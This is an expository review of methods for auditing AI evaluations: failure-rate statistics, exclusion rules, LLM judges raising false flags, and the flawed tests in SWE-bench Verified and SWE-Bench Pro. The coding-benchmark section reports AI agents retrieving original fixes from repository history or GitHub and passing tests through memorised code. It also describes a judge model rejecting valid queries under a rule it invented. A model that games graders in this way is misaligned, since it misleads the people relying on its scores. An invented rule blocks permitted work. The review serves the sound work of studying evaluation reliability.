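The at-least-as-good category combines answers equal to the baseline's with answers that are better. An evaluator can exclude both when counting gross harm, which is the number of answers that got worse. The net effect is the number that got worse minus the number that got better, so calculating it requires separating "equal" from "better".

The evaluator also has to look for improvements in all the pairs. Schelpe's reviewer could find them only among the flagged pairs, but the treatment's answer may also be better in pairs that the panel called slightly different, or that it called equivalent because a judge missed the error in the baseline. Four flagged pairs out of 19 in which the treatment's answer was at least as good therefore cannot show that improvements balance harms over all 800 pairs.

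The number of answers that change can be much larger than the net change in the score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined language models compressed to use less memory. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong was often above 5% and reached 13.6%. The flips went in both directions and largely cancelled out. In Schelpe's companion paper, one run had 149 passes in 200 with the full prompt and 148 with the shortened one. The totals for each model imply that at least 2 answers got worse and at least 1 got better, but they are also compatible with 52 getting worse and 51 getting better.

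McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a net change is larger than chance would produce. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that only the changed pairs enter the test, because pairs with the same result on both sides carry no information about a difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish, uses the exact version for counts like these. The test assumes that the change has no net effect, so each changed pair is equally likely to favour either side. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

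The second corpus has 2 confirmed failures, 4 at-least-as-good cases and 4 unread flags. If the unread flags are harmless and the at-least-as-good cases are all improvements, 2 cases are worse and 4 are better. If each of these six cases were equally likely to be worse or better, 22 of the 64 possible sequences would have two or fewer worse cases. Doubling 22/64 to cover both directions gives p = 0.69, which is no evidence of a difference. The table gives the other combinations.

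| | At-least-as-good cases are all better | At-least-as-good cases are all equal |
|---|---|---|
| Unread flags are all harmless | 2 worse, 4 better: p = 0.69 | 2 worse, 0 better: p = 0.50 |
| Unread flags are all harms | 6 worse, 4 better: p = 0.75 | 6 worse, 0 better: p = 0.03 |

The bottom row shows no evidence of harm if the category means "better", but a statistically significant harm if it means "equal". The bottom right cell is a worst case rather than a finding, because nobody counted the improvements outside the flags, but it can't be ruled out from the published labels.

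Six changed pairs is also the minimum for a significant result at the 5% level, because even five changes in the same direction give p = 2/32, or 0.06. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) does not report the test with fewer than five changed pairs.

A high p-value does not show that the treatment is safe, since a small study can easily miss a real harm. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone claiming equivalence should declare an acceptable margin and test whether the net change lies within it. The required sample size depends on how many answers change. When improvements and harms are about equal, the standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of changed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. With 4 changed pairs in 200 it is 1.0 percentage point, and with 20 it is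 2.2, so even an observed net change of zero in the second evaluation would not rule out a loss of 4 points.

Some answers would have changed without the treatment, so the deduplication study needed to compare the baseline with itself, using the same panel and audit. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) makes a similar comparison for rankings of models that answer questions from retrieved text. It counts how often compressing the text reverses the order of two models, then subtracts how often the order reverses when the evaluation is repeated on uncompressed text. In one version of the analysis, the difference was 15.2 percentage points on one dataset and 32.7 on another, so chance could not explain the effect.

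The same subtraction might leave very few flags in the deduplication study. If comparing the baseline with itself also produced 20 flags in 800 pairs, only 3 of the 23 would be attributable to the missing duplicates. That estimate would be rough, because the 95% interval for the excess runs from about −10 to +16 flags, or −1.2 to +2.0 percentage points, if the two counts are treated as independent. Mixing the control pairs into the audit without labels would also keep the reviewer from knowing which flags count against the treatment.

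Judges also add noise. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge scored answer relevancy twice on identical retrieved text and gave 0.4923 and 0.4111. The paper therefore does not report an effect as an improvement if it is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. But two runs give only a crude measure of that spread. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) estimated its noise level at 5.37% from two runs, so it treated a difference of 4.42% (13 of 294 items) as unresolved. An estimate below 4.42% would have made the same difference count as real. Two runs also cannot distinguish ordinary variation from a temporary fault in the service that hosts the model.

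Schelpe's companion paper excluded a classification task from its main claim about quality, citing the varying scores that identical prompts received. A small harm is hard to detect on a noisy task, but the paper could have subtracted the noise and kept the task as evidence.

### Whether the denominator should change at all

The argument for excluding cases before reporting a rate is that evaluators should not publish known errors. If a reviewer finds that a flag marks two wordings of the same fact, counting that flag as a failure measures how strict the panel is. Readers also can't compare raw rates from studies that used different judges. A developer who acts on the raw rate may abandon a harmless change.

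Critics can reply that whoever makes the exclusions has usually seen the results. Also, a review limited to flags can only lower the failure count, because it can't add failures that were never flagged. On the second corpus, the review removed 17 of the 19 flags that the reviewer read from the count.

Clinical researchers generally keep the denominator fixed. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance for trial protocols, says the analysis needs to include everyone randomised, in the group to which they were assigned. This is the intention-to-treat principle. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, and selectively removing participants can undo that. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the matching guidance for published reports, participants excluded after assignment are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

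The 2026 letter *Matters arising* concerns a trial of clot-dissolving treatment in 22 patients. The investigators excluded a patient whose treatment stopped because of severe chest pain, so the analysis may have left out a harm caused by the treatment. The trial's figure and text also differ on whether the analysis included 13 or 12 patients from one group. The deduplication audit's broad definition of a defective item could hide a harm in the same way as the exclusion of that patient.

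The analogy is limited because the two groups in a trial are different people, while in a paired evaluation the baseline and the treatment answer the same questions. Removing a question removes one answer from each side, so the comparison stays balanced. Reviewers could still choose which questions to remove based on the outcomes, but checking every question without seeing the outputs prevents this.

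A fixed denominator is not always the cautious choice either. The deduplication study resembles a non-inferiority trial in medicine, which tests whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than the old one. Xie, Parpia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methods of Analysis in Randomized Noninferiority Trials* that patients who don't follow their assigned treatment make the two groups look more alike. Keeping them in the analysis makes it easier to conclude, wrongly, that the new treatment is within that margin. Excluding them can bias the result in either direction, so current recommendations are to report both analyses.

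Defective items can make a harm look smaller in the same way. Suppose 40 of 200 questions are so vague that the model asks for clarification with or without the duplicates, and 6 of the other 160 answers get worse. The failure rate is 3.0% with all the questions and 3.75% with only the 160 sound ones. If the vague questions produced flags instead, keeping them would raise the rate, so an evaluator can't tell which way defective items bias the rate without checking them.

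Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues (2020), in *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials*, describe a trial whose investigators enrolled 347 young people with HIV and lung disease, then found that height measurements had been inconsistent and that 11 participants did not meet the lung-function criterion. The investigators first proposed withdrawing the 11. The trial's oversight committees advised keeping them in the main analysis and reporting a second analysis without them, partly because lung function varies over the day and some of them might have met the criterion on a retest. The estimated effect on the lung-function score was 0.06 with the 11 and 0.07 without.

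Rehman and colleagues recommend exclusion for a clearer mistake, such as giving an infection drug to someone who turns out not to be infected. The same distinction works for test items. A question about the moons of an unnamed planet should be excluded, while a question with a debatable reference answer should stay in the main count and be excluded only from a second one. Rehman and colleagues also recommend deciding on exclusions before the analysis plan is final, keeping the sponsor out of the decision, and reporting the result of the opposite choice.

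The rules to settle in advance include those in the scoring software. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports that changing the filter that extracts final answers raised a model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6%, with identical model output. That was one model on one task, but no exclusion in the deduplication study had nearly as large an effect.

Schelpe publishes the counts before and after the audit side by side, which is the most important part of reporting both choices. A breakdown of every category by model would let readers who accept the audit's findings on false flags, but doubt those on defective items, use the counts that exclude only the false flags.

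## Answers checked against sources, where flags that looked false were correct

The deduplication audit removed most of the flags its reviewer read, but the human reviewer in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) found no definite false alarms among the 25 reviewed flags that automatic scoring had marked as false positives.

### One planted claim and two questions

To test whether a judge is lenient towards answers written by the same model, Selvam and Ghosh needed answers with a known error. They took 300 questions with source passages from GaRAGe, a public benchmark, and had a language model change one claim that each answer depended on, in every passage that stated it. For example, the rise in attendance in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, in Caitlin Clark's first season was changed from 48% to 35%. The main results use the 275 questions that passed every check, including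 one that no passage still gave the old value.

GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged each answer against the original passages, without being told that anything had changed. A judge should flag "35%" in an answer because that figure doesn't match the original passage.

Only about half of the answers repeated the planted claim. Others avoided it, declined to answer or reported that the passages conflicted. To score the judges, GPT-5.4 therefore labelled whether each answer had adopted the claim, in a separate step and this time with access to the alteration. A flag counted as a true positive if the answer had adopted the claim and as a false positive if it had avoided it.

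The judges had the broader task of flagging any factual error, checked against the original passages. An answer can avoid the planted claim but get something else wrong, and when a judge correctly flagged such an error, the flag was counted as a false positive.

One question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected the reporting of operating leases. The alteration changed "proactive initiatives targeting compliance failures" to "detailed audits of financial reporting accuracy" in a passage about the SEC's 2024 report. GPT's answer avoided that claim, but said that recent changes had made the reporting of operating leases more focused on the balance sheet, citing ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases. Grok flagged the answer because the passages attribute ASC 842 to the FASB, the private board that writes US accounting standards, and none of them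 links the SEC's changes to the lease rules. The flag was scored as a false positive, although it was right that the answer had credited the SEC with another body's rule.

The judges raised 1,348 flags on the 275 questions, and 209 of them (15.5%) counted as false positives under the labels. Of these, 176 were on responses that declined to answer or reported a conflict. The judges were not flagging everything, since they raised no flags in 42 verdicts where a model ignored the altered passages and gave the original value.

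### The review of 88 cases

Selvam and Ghosh drew up a queue of 153 cases for human review, shuffled it, and completed the first 88.

| Automatic score | Meaning | Reviewed | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Avoided the planted claim, flagged | 25 | 22 other real errors, 2 labelling mistakes, 1 unclear, 0 false alarms |
| True positive | Adopted it, flagged | 23 | 21 correct, 1 right verdict for the wrong reason, 1 labelling mistake |
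| False negative | Adopted it, not flagged | 9 | 6 real misses, 3 labels that were too broad |
| True negative | Avoided it, not flagged | 31 | 31 correct |

The two answers listed as labelling mistakes in the first row had adopted the planted claim, so the judge was right to flag at least 24 of the 25.

If a share p of all the apparent false positives were false alarms, the chance of seeing none in 25 would be (1 − p)²⁵, which falls to 5% when p is 11.3%. The paper uses a common shortcut, 3 divided by the sample size, to get an upper bound on p of about 12%.

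That calculation assumes a random sample, but the queue took at most 12 cases from each combination of answer type and score. Refusals to answer account for 130 of the 209 apparent false positives (62%) but only 8 of the 25 reviewed. None of those 8 was a false alarm, but the true share in that group could still be as high as 31%. Selvam and Ghosh say that the review can explain why the apparent false positives arise but cannot estimate how common false alarms are. One person made all the decisions, so the review also doesn't measure how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

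The reviewer's strict standard also matters, because 15 of the 25 flags were on answers that declined to respond or reported a conflict. One model, asked how National Dog Month affects adoption rates, replied that some passages say it promotes adoption while others say it discourages it. This accurately described the altered passages the model was given, but it is false of the originals, which were all the judges saw. Flagging such an answer is correct under the judge's instructions, even though the experiment created the error. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that a narrower standard would treat some of these flags as artifacts of the design.

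The review also complicates the study's main finding. On answers that adopted the planted claim, judges caught their own model's errors about as often as the other judges did (a difference of −0.5 percentage points, 95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). On answers that avoided it, judges flagged their own model 4.3 points less often than the other two judges did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to the mismatch between label and task, and see no evidence of leniency. But all three judges had the same answer and the same instructions. If the other judges' flags were correct, the judge that didn't flag the answer missed a real error, as a lenient judge would. The gap amounts to about 16 flags on some 360 answers. The 31 true negatives contained no missed errors, but a sample of that size is consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, so 16 missed errors are still possible.

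The one verdict that was right for the wrong reason would not affect a failure rate, but it matters to a developer who uses the judge's explanation to fix the system. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had human reviewers separately check the reasoning behind flags on steps that AI agents took in customer-service and coding tasks. Reviewers agreed with the strongest judge about where an error was in roughly 88% of cases, but accepted both the location and the reasoning in only about 65%.

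### A production judge that invented a rule

Other judges do raise mostly false flags. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined the last step of an industrial system that generates questions about a table of telecom customers and SQL database queries to answer them. In that step, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini read the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, then judged whether the query answered the question. Analysts repeatedly found that it had rejected sensible queries for mistaken reasons.

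Two of the paper's authors relabelled 234 cases, mostly ones the judge had flagged, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 192 queries faithful to the question and 42 unfaithful. The judge had flagged 148 of the faithful queries (77.1%) and 36 of the unfaithful ones, so 80% of its flags in this set were false. Its agreement with the authors' consensus was barely better than chance (kappa 0.04). However, the set deliberately concentrates on disputed cases, and kappa was 0.42 on 200 cases drawn at random.

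Authors who label their own evaluation data may share assumptions, so an outside annotator relabelled all 234 cases without seeing the earlier labels or the models' verdicts. The annotator agreed with the consensus on 224 cases (kappa 0.85) and called the query unfaithful in 7 of the 10 disagreements. Even if the annotator was right in all 10, at least 141 of the 148 corrections would still stand.

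The authors attribute 98 of the 148 false flags (66%) to a rule the judge invented. A column that grades customers contains the letters A to D and also "E" and "z", which are legitimate codes for "other" and "not provided". When the judge saw these codes in the result, it rejected the query for including "invalid grades", although the question had not asked to exclude any grade.

Hiding the result rows from the judge cleared 93 of those 98 flags and raised kappa to 0.37, but the judge then missed 60% of the unfaithful queries, up from 14%. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the original prompt, and Liu and colleagues now use it for routine work.

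The evidence for what caused the false flags is much weaker than the evidence that they were false. The causes were first sorted by searching the judge's written reasons for key phrases, and a second coder then sorted the same 148 cases. The two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of only 0.29 across seven categories, and 0.47 when the choice was reduced to "invented grade rule" or "anything else". The second coder recognised 68% of the cases that the search had attributed to the grade rule. This coder was a model, and a human would have been a better check. The appendix describes it as different from any judge under audit, but names it as gpt-4o-mini, the model whose mistakes it was sorting.

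### The judge's question decides which flags are false

Before deleting flags that contradict the label, an auditor has to check that the label and the judge's instructions define an error in the same way. Deleting all such flags would be right in the SQL audit, because the human label covered the same question the judge was given, and the judge had added a requirement of its own. With the planted claims, it would remove at least 22 correct flags out of 25, because the label covered a narrower question.

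In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. A manual audit of all 606 flags found 284 real errors and 235 mistakes by the checking model. Another 50 flagged claims were correct according to an outside source and did not contradict the guideline, and 37 followed a different version of it. The number of correct flags depends on whether the definition of a correct flag includes these last two groups.

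| Definition of an error | Correct flags | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong even if other sources and guideline versions are accepted | 284 | 46.9% |
| Conflicts with this version of the guideline | 321 | 53.0% |
| Conflicts with this version or goes beyond it | 371 | 61.2% |

The second row is based on the assumption that a claim taken from another version conflicts with this version. This definition is the closest to the checking model's instructions, which were to refute only claims that a passage clearly contradicts and to call the rest "supported" or "unverifiable". The paper's conclusion that trusting the checker would roughly double the error count is based on the first definition. The overstatement is slightly smaller by the checker's own instructions.

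Some of the 235 apparent checker mistakes may have been correct flags. The study's clinical expert reviewed the claims that the audit had labelled as real errors and downgraded 3 of 62 (the 606 flags include many repeats of the same claim). The paper reports no such review of the claims labelled as checker mistakes, so the expert could only lower the number of real errors. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the checker on 113 of the 235. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to judge them harshly. Masimov and colleagues suggest re-examining these 113.

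Labels can also be incomplete. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a widely used collection of answers, annotators marked statements that the source passages do not support. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that three judges flagged 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of 176 answers with no marked statements. The paper says that its data cannot show whether the annotators missed errors or the answers were sound. Missed errors plausibly explain many of these flags, because *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that re-annotating 408 examples from the collection raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. The judge that flagged 97.7% may still be unreliable, since a judge that flags nearly everything will flag answers with missed errors whether or not it can detect those errors.

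Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked disagreements between models and human labels in a sample of 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They inspected 344 disagreements and found that the label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. Three judges had already discarded any disagreement in which the model's reasoning looked poor, so these 344 were not typical. After the team fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a small specialised model called MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine.

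A correct flag does not always belong in the failure count. Grok was right about the SEC answer, but an evaluator should count it only when measuring how often answers contradict their sources, not how often models repeat a planted claim. If judges name the claim they are flagging, as they did for Selvam and Ghosh, a reviewer can separate flags on the planted claim from flags on other errors without running the judges again. A text search for the planted wording would not be enough, because the judges often paraphrased. The claim they named contained that wording in only 71% to 84% of cases, depending on which model judged and which one answered.

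*RAGTruth* used a similar method for statements that may be true but do not appear in the source. It marked them as errors, because the task was to answer from the source alone, and tagged them "implicit_true". Users who care only about false statements can filter them out.

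## Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

Evaluators can grade code with a test script, which avoids disputes over a judge's wording. But programmers usually write these scripts with one solution in mind, so a script may reject another solution that works. Audits in 2026 found this fault in many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that developers have widely used to compare coding models.

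### How hidden tests grade a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue". A programmer then submits a code change, called a pull request, often with tests that check it. Each task gives a model the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change. The model writes a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests.

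The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the programmer's original change, so they check whether the patch fixes the problem. Tests in the second set pass both before and after that change, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with unfair tests or unclear issues. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

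### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, improvement in the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with scores at around 81%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures come from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3, an older model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

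| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions that the issue does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other defects | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. According to the issue, pylint's diagrams should show the data types that programmers declare in their code. The original programmer wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load.

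A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has wide tests. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the answer x = 0 when the given number is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed that bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. The task describes only the x = 0 bug, so a model can fix it correctly and still fail the tests.

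### How much of the benchmark is defective

The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. An earlier report for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), estimated 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that share to all 85 tasks gives an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives 10%.

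The two audits differ mainly in how many hard tasks they call defective. An error rate of 10% means 50 defective tasks. If 35% of hard tasks were defective, it would take about 143 hard tasks to produce those 50, nearly the same number as OpenAI audited. Brand and Denain describe their standard as deliberately strict, so a more lenient standard is unlikely to explain their lower figure. They may have missed defects that six engineers and a second team would find. Chance also explains part of the gap, since the 95% interval for 14 of 40 runs from 22% to 50%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group's current page on the benchmark, repeats the 5% to 10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

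*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) later examined all 500 tasks. It gave two language models each task's issue and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks with known answers, the pair had caught 89% of the overspecified ones (those whose tests require details the issue leaves open) and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Adjusting for those errors barely changes the 23% estimate.

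This suggests that 16% is too low, but the definitions differ. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as overspecified if even one reasonable fix would fail its tests, while OpenAI counted defects that made a task extremely difficult or impossible. Aggarwal and Hu's results also somewhat support the assumption that few of the tasks OpenAI did not audit have strict tests. Among tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved, the two models flagged only 5%, close to their rate of false flags.

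### One score under four rules

Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 defective ones. It has then failed 51 defective tasks and 49 of the 418 sound ones. The figure of 31 comes from OpenAI's audit, which reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

| Treatment of the 82 defective tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
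| Keep every verdict | 100 of 500 | 20.0% |
| Exclude all 82 | 49 of 418 | 11.7% |
| Exclude only the 51 that the model failed | 49 of 449 | 10.9% |
| Count those 51 as passes | 49 of 500 | 9.8% |

These numbers are realistic. The model passes 88% of the sound tasks and 38% of the defective ones. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions solved, on average, 88% of unflagged tasks and 31% of flagged ones.

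The best rule is again to exclude every defective item, whether the model passes or fails it. The choice of rule matters even more when comparing two models. Suppose a second model does equally well on the sound tasks but passes none of the defective ones. It scores 73.8% against the first model's 80%, but the first model's lead may come entirely from having seen the original fixes in training. With all 82 defective tasks excluded, both models score 88.3%.

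The last rule assumes that all 51 rejected patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu tested that kind of assumption by having a language model loosen the overspecified tests, then regrading 2,186 failed patches with the new tests. Of these, 61% passed. At that rate, about 31 of the 51 failures would become passes, for a failure rate of 13.8%. Some of the newly passing patches may still be wrong, because loosening a sound test can let a wrong patch through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, to each of the top 30 submissions.

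All these corrections lower the failure rate, because OpenAI picked tasks on which a model often failed. Weak tests cause the opposite error by letting wrong patches pass, so an audit of failures is a poor way to find them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. If the same share of the 369 passes on sound tasks were wrong, the model in the example would have 73 more failures, and its failure rate would be 29% (122 of 418), compared with the original 20%.

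The stronger tests can also be unfair. Before their main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the original fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct, so the 29% figure illustrates how large the effect could be.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with larger tasks in several programming languages. Its public part has 731 tasks. Each task comes with written requirements and a description of the functions the tests expect, to reduce unfair failures. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too.

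In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before seeing the automated analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with it.

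The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and attributed what it had called wide tests to "underspecified prompts". It also added categories for misleading prompts, which point a model towards the wrong behavior, and low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

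The two reviews agreed more on whether a task was broken than on what was wrong with it. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several defects in one task. The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. An agent that studies failed attempts is unlikely to notice a test that nearly every attempt passes.

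OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet their total of 249 omits 37 of the 286 flagged tasks. Those 37 may have fallen below some threshold of severity or agreement, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The engineers also reviewed only flagged tasks, so nobody knows how often they would have called an ordinary task broken, or how many defects remain in the 445 unflagged tasks.

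OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation after five months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. Other researchers therefore cannot check those verdicts or recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks excluded. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark if there is one.

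### Why models pass broken tasks

A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. On SWE-bench Verified, we can't infer from a score of 400 passes that a model passed any broken tasks, because all 400 could be among the 418 sound ones.

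The minimum depends on which review is right about the number of broken tasks.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

Weak tests, the simplest explanation for such passes, can't account for all of them. Even if the model passed every task whose main defect was low coverage, it must also have passed 26 to 36 tasks that were broken in some other way.

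*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post from the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, gives examples of both kinds of fault from 100 randomly chosen tasks, which its author reviewed with Claude's help. One task is to let forum users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. In a task from the software project flipt, the original programmer mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests copy the mistake and expect "false" when checking whether 3 is missing from a list that doesn't contain it. A correct patch fails this test, but a model that has memorized the faulty code could pass.

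Contamination helps a model with narrow or wide tests because the model may have read the original code during training, including names that a task never gives. OpenAI's first audit describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1 and decided to add it.

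OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced an original fix or exact details of a task. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI had another judge check that it had not leaked too much in the strongest cases. Using the same method on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete fix, so memory is a weaker explanation there.

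Some models looked up the answer. Datacurve, a startup launching a rival benchmark, audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found that the test environments contained each project's full history, including the original fix. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 retrieved that fix in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Deleting the history doesn't prevent copying if the model can reach the internet. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that an unnamed frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

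A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing what the original programmer did. When Aggarwal and Hu's two judges checked tasks known to be sound, they flagged four whose tests required a choice the issue left open, such as an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed those tests. Most programmers might make the same choice, in which case the strict test does little harm.

### How often the tests gave the wrong verdict

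Datacurve's audit estimated how many verdicts were wrong. A count of broken tasks does not show this, since a model may pass or fail a broken task for good reasons. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and collected three attempts at each from ten model configurations. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve's summary gives 8% false positives, where the tests accepted a wrong patch, and 25% false negatives, where they rejected a correct one. VentureBeat gives the more precise figures of 8.5% and 24%, so Datacurve's 25% appears to be loosely rounded or to come from a slightly different count.

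VentureBeat adds the two rates, 24% and 8.5%, and reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. Adding them is valid only if both are shares of all attempts. If 24% is the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, and 8.5% is the share of wrong patches that they accepted, the overall error rate must lie between the two. VentureBeat's wording fits this reading better.

No human made these verdicts. The 900 attempts also cover only 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could change the result considerably. Datacurve had an interest in the outcome because it has its own benchmark, where the same judge found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. However, VentureBeat reports that the company published the tasks and all the attempts, so outsiders can check this audit more easily than OpenAI's.

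### Repairing the tasks

Scale AI later repaired the benchmark with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged. The engineers concluded that 45 of these tasks had been flagged wrongly. If a test checked something that the instructions left out, they added it to the instructions, unless that would give the solution away. They did not rewrite tests to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests.

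Including changes from a wider review, the project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480 (66%). That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but the figures don't conflict. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to files that control the grading, for instance to stop unrelated tests from running. In 141 tasks (19%), the tests required something unstated, which is the category closest to OpenAI's strict and underspecified tasks. Another 33 tasks had tests that were too weak, and the project discarded them because the engineers' job did not include writing new tests.

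Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The new instructions tell models things they previously had to guess, and newer models are better, so this score does not mean that nearly all earlier failures were false flags. The repair may also slightly favor some models. One of the audits looked for unfair failures only in attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so a test that wrongly rejected only Gemini's patches was less likely to be noticed.

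### Correct results marked as failures

CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the makers' account from December 2025, explains that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had pointed out grading errors. The makers checked the agent's answers to eight affected tasks and accepted all of them. They also removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. The score rose to 95%.

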